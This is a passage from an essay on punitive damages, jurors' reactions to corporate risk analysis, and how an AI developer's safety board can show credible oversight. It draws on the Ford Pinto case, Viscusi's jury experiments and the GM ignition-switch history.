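Two engineers who knew about the tests said they had no power to change the design. Ford argued that they were not managers, but the court replied that whoever decided against a fix was exercising managerial authority, whatever their title. A developer therefore cannot avoid punitive damages by letting a junior employee make its most important safety decisions.

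Ford also complained that the jury instructions would let jurors punish almost any design, because a safer one is nearly always possible. The court agreed that malice requires disregarding a probable injury, not just a possible one, but found the wording had not affected the verdict. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because someone is almost certain to be harmed even if the risk to each user is tiny. A fair test would have to consider how large the risk was and how easily the company could have reduced it.

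People often confuse the report in this case with another Ford document, which valued a life at about $200,000. The law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that the second document concerned fires in rollovers and covered American cars generally, and that the *Grimshaw* jury never saw it. The confusion shows that such a calculation can badly damage a company's reputation even when it has little to do with the accident.

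Courts have since limited the punitive damages a jury can award. In *Romo v. Ford Motor Co*, a case about a different Ford vehicle, the US Supreme Court told a California appeals court in 2003 to reconsider a $290 million punitive award. The appeals court reexamined *Grimshaw* and cut the award to about $23.7 million.

### Do jurors punish companies for analyzing risk?

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, tested whether jurors hold a risk analysis against the company that did it. For *Corporate Risk Analysis*, he had 489 people eligible for jury service each read one version of a description of a car with a dangerous electrical system. The company had not made a design change that would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life. Courts had already ordered it to pay the victims' families $800,000. The participants read standard jury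 instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, summarizes the results along with those of a second experiment on 206 people:

| What the company did | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
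| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as regulators then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Second experiment: an engineer's analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Second experiment: analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The third row is the most surprising, because the mock jurors wanted to punish this company most even though the change was not worth making by the government's own method. At $3 million per life, preventing ten deaths was worth $30 million, and the change cost $40 million. Viscusi suggests that the higher value gave jurors a larger number to exceed when they wanted to send the company a message.

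These results give a company less reason to avoid analysis than they first appear to. Of the people who read about the company that did no analysis, 85% still wanted to punish it. That company had suspected "some risk", so the experiment did not test a company that knew nothing. In the second experiment, the explanation brought the median award back down to $1 million. A developer that can show a jury how its safety board's earlier reviews led to fixes might get a similar reduction.

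Robert MacCoun, a psychologist who studies juries, accepted Viscusi's findings but questioned his interpretation. Viscusi had blamed hindsight bias, the tendency to think an accident was more predictable than it was. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun replied that every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight could not explain why some versions of the case led to larger awards. The versions differed in the company's reason for not fixing the car. The participants may have thought it wrong to trade lives for money, which is a moral disagreement with economists rather than a mistake about probability.

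MacCoun also warned that such experiments can show that an effect exists but not how large it is in real trials. The participants decided alone, while real jurors deliberate in groups, which are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than mock jurors. MacCoun was skeptical of similar earlier findings because other studies had found hindsight bias in judges too.

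Real verdicts offer some support for Viscusi. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a fuel tank fire, after seeing an engineer's estimate that preventing such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. The victims said moving the tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi calculated that a proper value for life would have made moving the tank worth $77 per car, so the company's analysis was wrong as well as unpopular. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

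Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with an AI developer. Jurors might be harsher on one, because a company that writes about saving the world may look worse for putting a dollar value on a life. They might be more forgiving if the company weighed the danger against what users would lose, such as conversations that help lonely people, rather than against its own revenue.

### Does the law reward not looking?

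If a board's knowledge leads to punitive damages and its records help plaintiffs, a developer might conclude that it is safest to keep bad news from the board. Viscusi blames this reasoning for the culture at General Motors, which for years failed to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. In what employees called the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed that action was needed, knowing that none would follow. In the "GM salute", they folded their arms and pointed at one another. The company also told staff to avoid words such as "defect".

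The main reply is that a company pays compensation for dangers it should have known about, whether or not it looked for them. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court ruled against asbestos manufacturers, holding that they had to have an expert's knowledge of their products and test them for danger. There was evidence that none of them had tested the products' effects on the insulation workers who used them.

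In the chatbot example, a developer could still save money by not testing. Testing and delaying the launch costs $30 million. A developer that never tests avoids that cost but owes up to $60 million for the injuries the fix would have prevented, so it saves money only if it ends up paying less than $30 million. This could easily happen if many victims never connect their injuries with the chatbot or cannot prove that a test would have revealed the danger. A developer that tests and then launches without the fix faces the greatest legal risk, because it owes the same compensation, victims can prove their cases more easily, and punitive damages become likely.

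The law does give some advantage to people who do not know of a danger when a claim requires actual awareness. A developer that should have known of a danger but didn't is negligent, but it has not consciously disregarded it. Its directors have not ignored a red flag, and its executives have probably not deceived investors on purpose.

A company that deliberately avoids learning about a risk has less legal protection than one that is simply unaware of it. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson Products* (1985), a woman developed toxic shock syndrome after using the company's tampons. A California appeals court upheld punitive damages, partly because the company had done no further testing despite customer complaints. A chatbot developer that received a hundred complaints about self-harm and canceled its tests would run a similar risk. Directors who refused to set up any safety reporting could also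 face an oversight claim.

General Motors' experience also suggests that staying ignorant of safety problems is a poor financial strategy. In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost about $100 million, and it did not carry one out. It eventually attributed 124 deaths to the switch, paid nearly $600 million through a compensation fund and agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case. However, the company made those payments years later, and the managers who had nodded in meetings did not contribute to them.

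Viscusi has proposed protecting sound risk analyses by keeping them from the jury if they value lives as regulators do and show that a fix was not worth its cost. This would make companies somewhat less afraid to put their analyses in writing. But an AI developer would find the probability of harm harder to estimate than the value of a life, and it could produce a favorable analysis by choosing an optimistic estimate. The family's lawyers need to see the analysis to challenge that choice.

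Courts could instead rely less on written records. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose treating the safeguards built into an AI system as evidence of how much care its makers took. An expert could examine those safeguards even if the company had kept no minutes, so a developer would gain less from avoiding records. This evidence would be most useful for showing that safeguards were missing. It would not show whether anyone had warned the chief executive, so it could not resolve a claim for punitive damages.

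Overall, the law punishes companies more for finding risks and doing nothing than for not looking. That is a reasonable moral judgment, but it gives companies an incentive not to look if their victims are unlikely to win in court. Rules that require testing, like the European Union's, address this incentive better than lawsuits do.

### What makes a board's evidence believable

A developer that wants credit for its safety board has to convince a jury or judge that the board could have changed the outcome. The clearest sign is the board's authority, so approval from a board that can stop a launch means more than approval from one that can only advise, particularly if the board has used its power. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee had formally asked for delays to two models, which gave the company evidence that the committee's approval is not automatic.

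Lawyers will also ask who chose the board's members and what they stood to gain. They can easily attack a committee of managers whose bonuses depend on launch dates. Outside directors are harder to attack but may understand less of what they read. A board therefore probably needs some members with technical knowledge and others with no stake in the launch.

A safety board cannot act on information it never receives. Boeing's managers had to report significant safety incidents to the directors within 24 hours or as soon as practicable, and a chief safety officer briefed the directors twice a year, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *Boeing, Caremark, and the Evidence of Good-Faith Oversight*. An AI developer could give its safety board a list of every model in use, including versions that partners such as Microsoft have released, so that the board could spot any model it had never reviewed.

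The same article recommends that a board verify a fix worked before closing an issue, and escalate recurring problems. The chatbot company's safety board, for instance, would need to read the monthly injury figures it had asked for. If the figures rose for three months, the board would need to ask again about the four-week fix, because by then it could no longer rely on the engineers' original estimate.

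The minutes should record the board's questions, disagreements and reasons, including any that might look bad later. Minutes that say only that the board "discussed safety and approved the launch" give a plaintiff little to quote, but they also leave the directors with little to rely on in their defense. The lead tester can still testify that she told the directors the fix would prevent three-quarters of the injuries.
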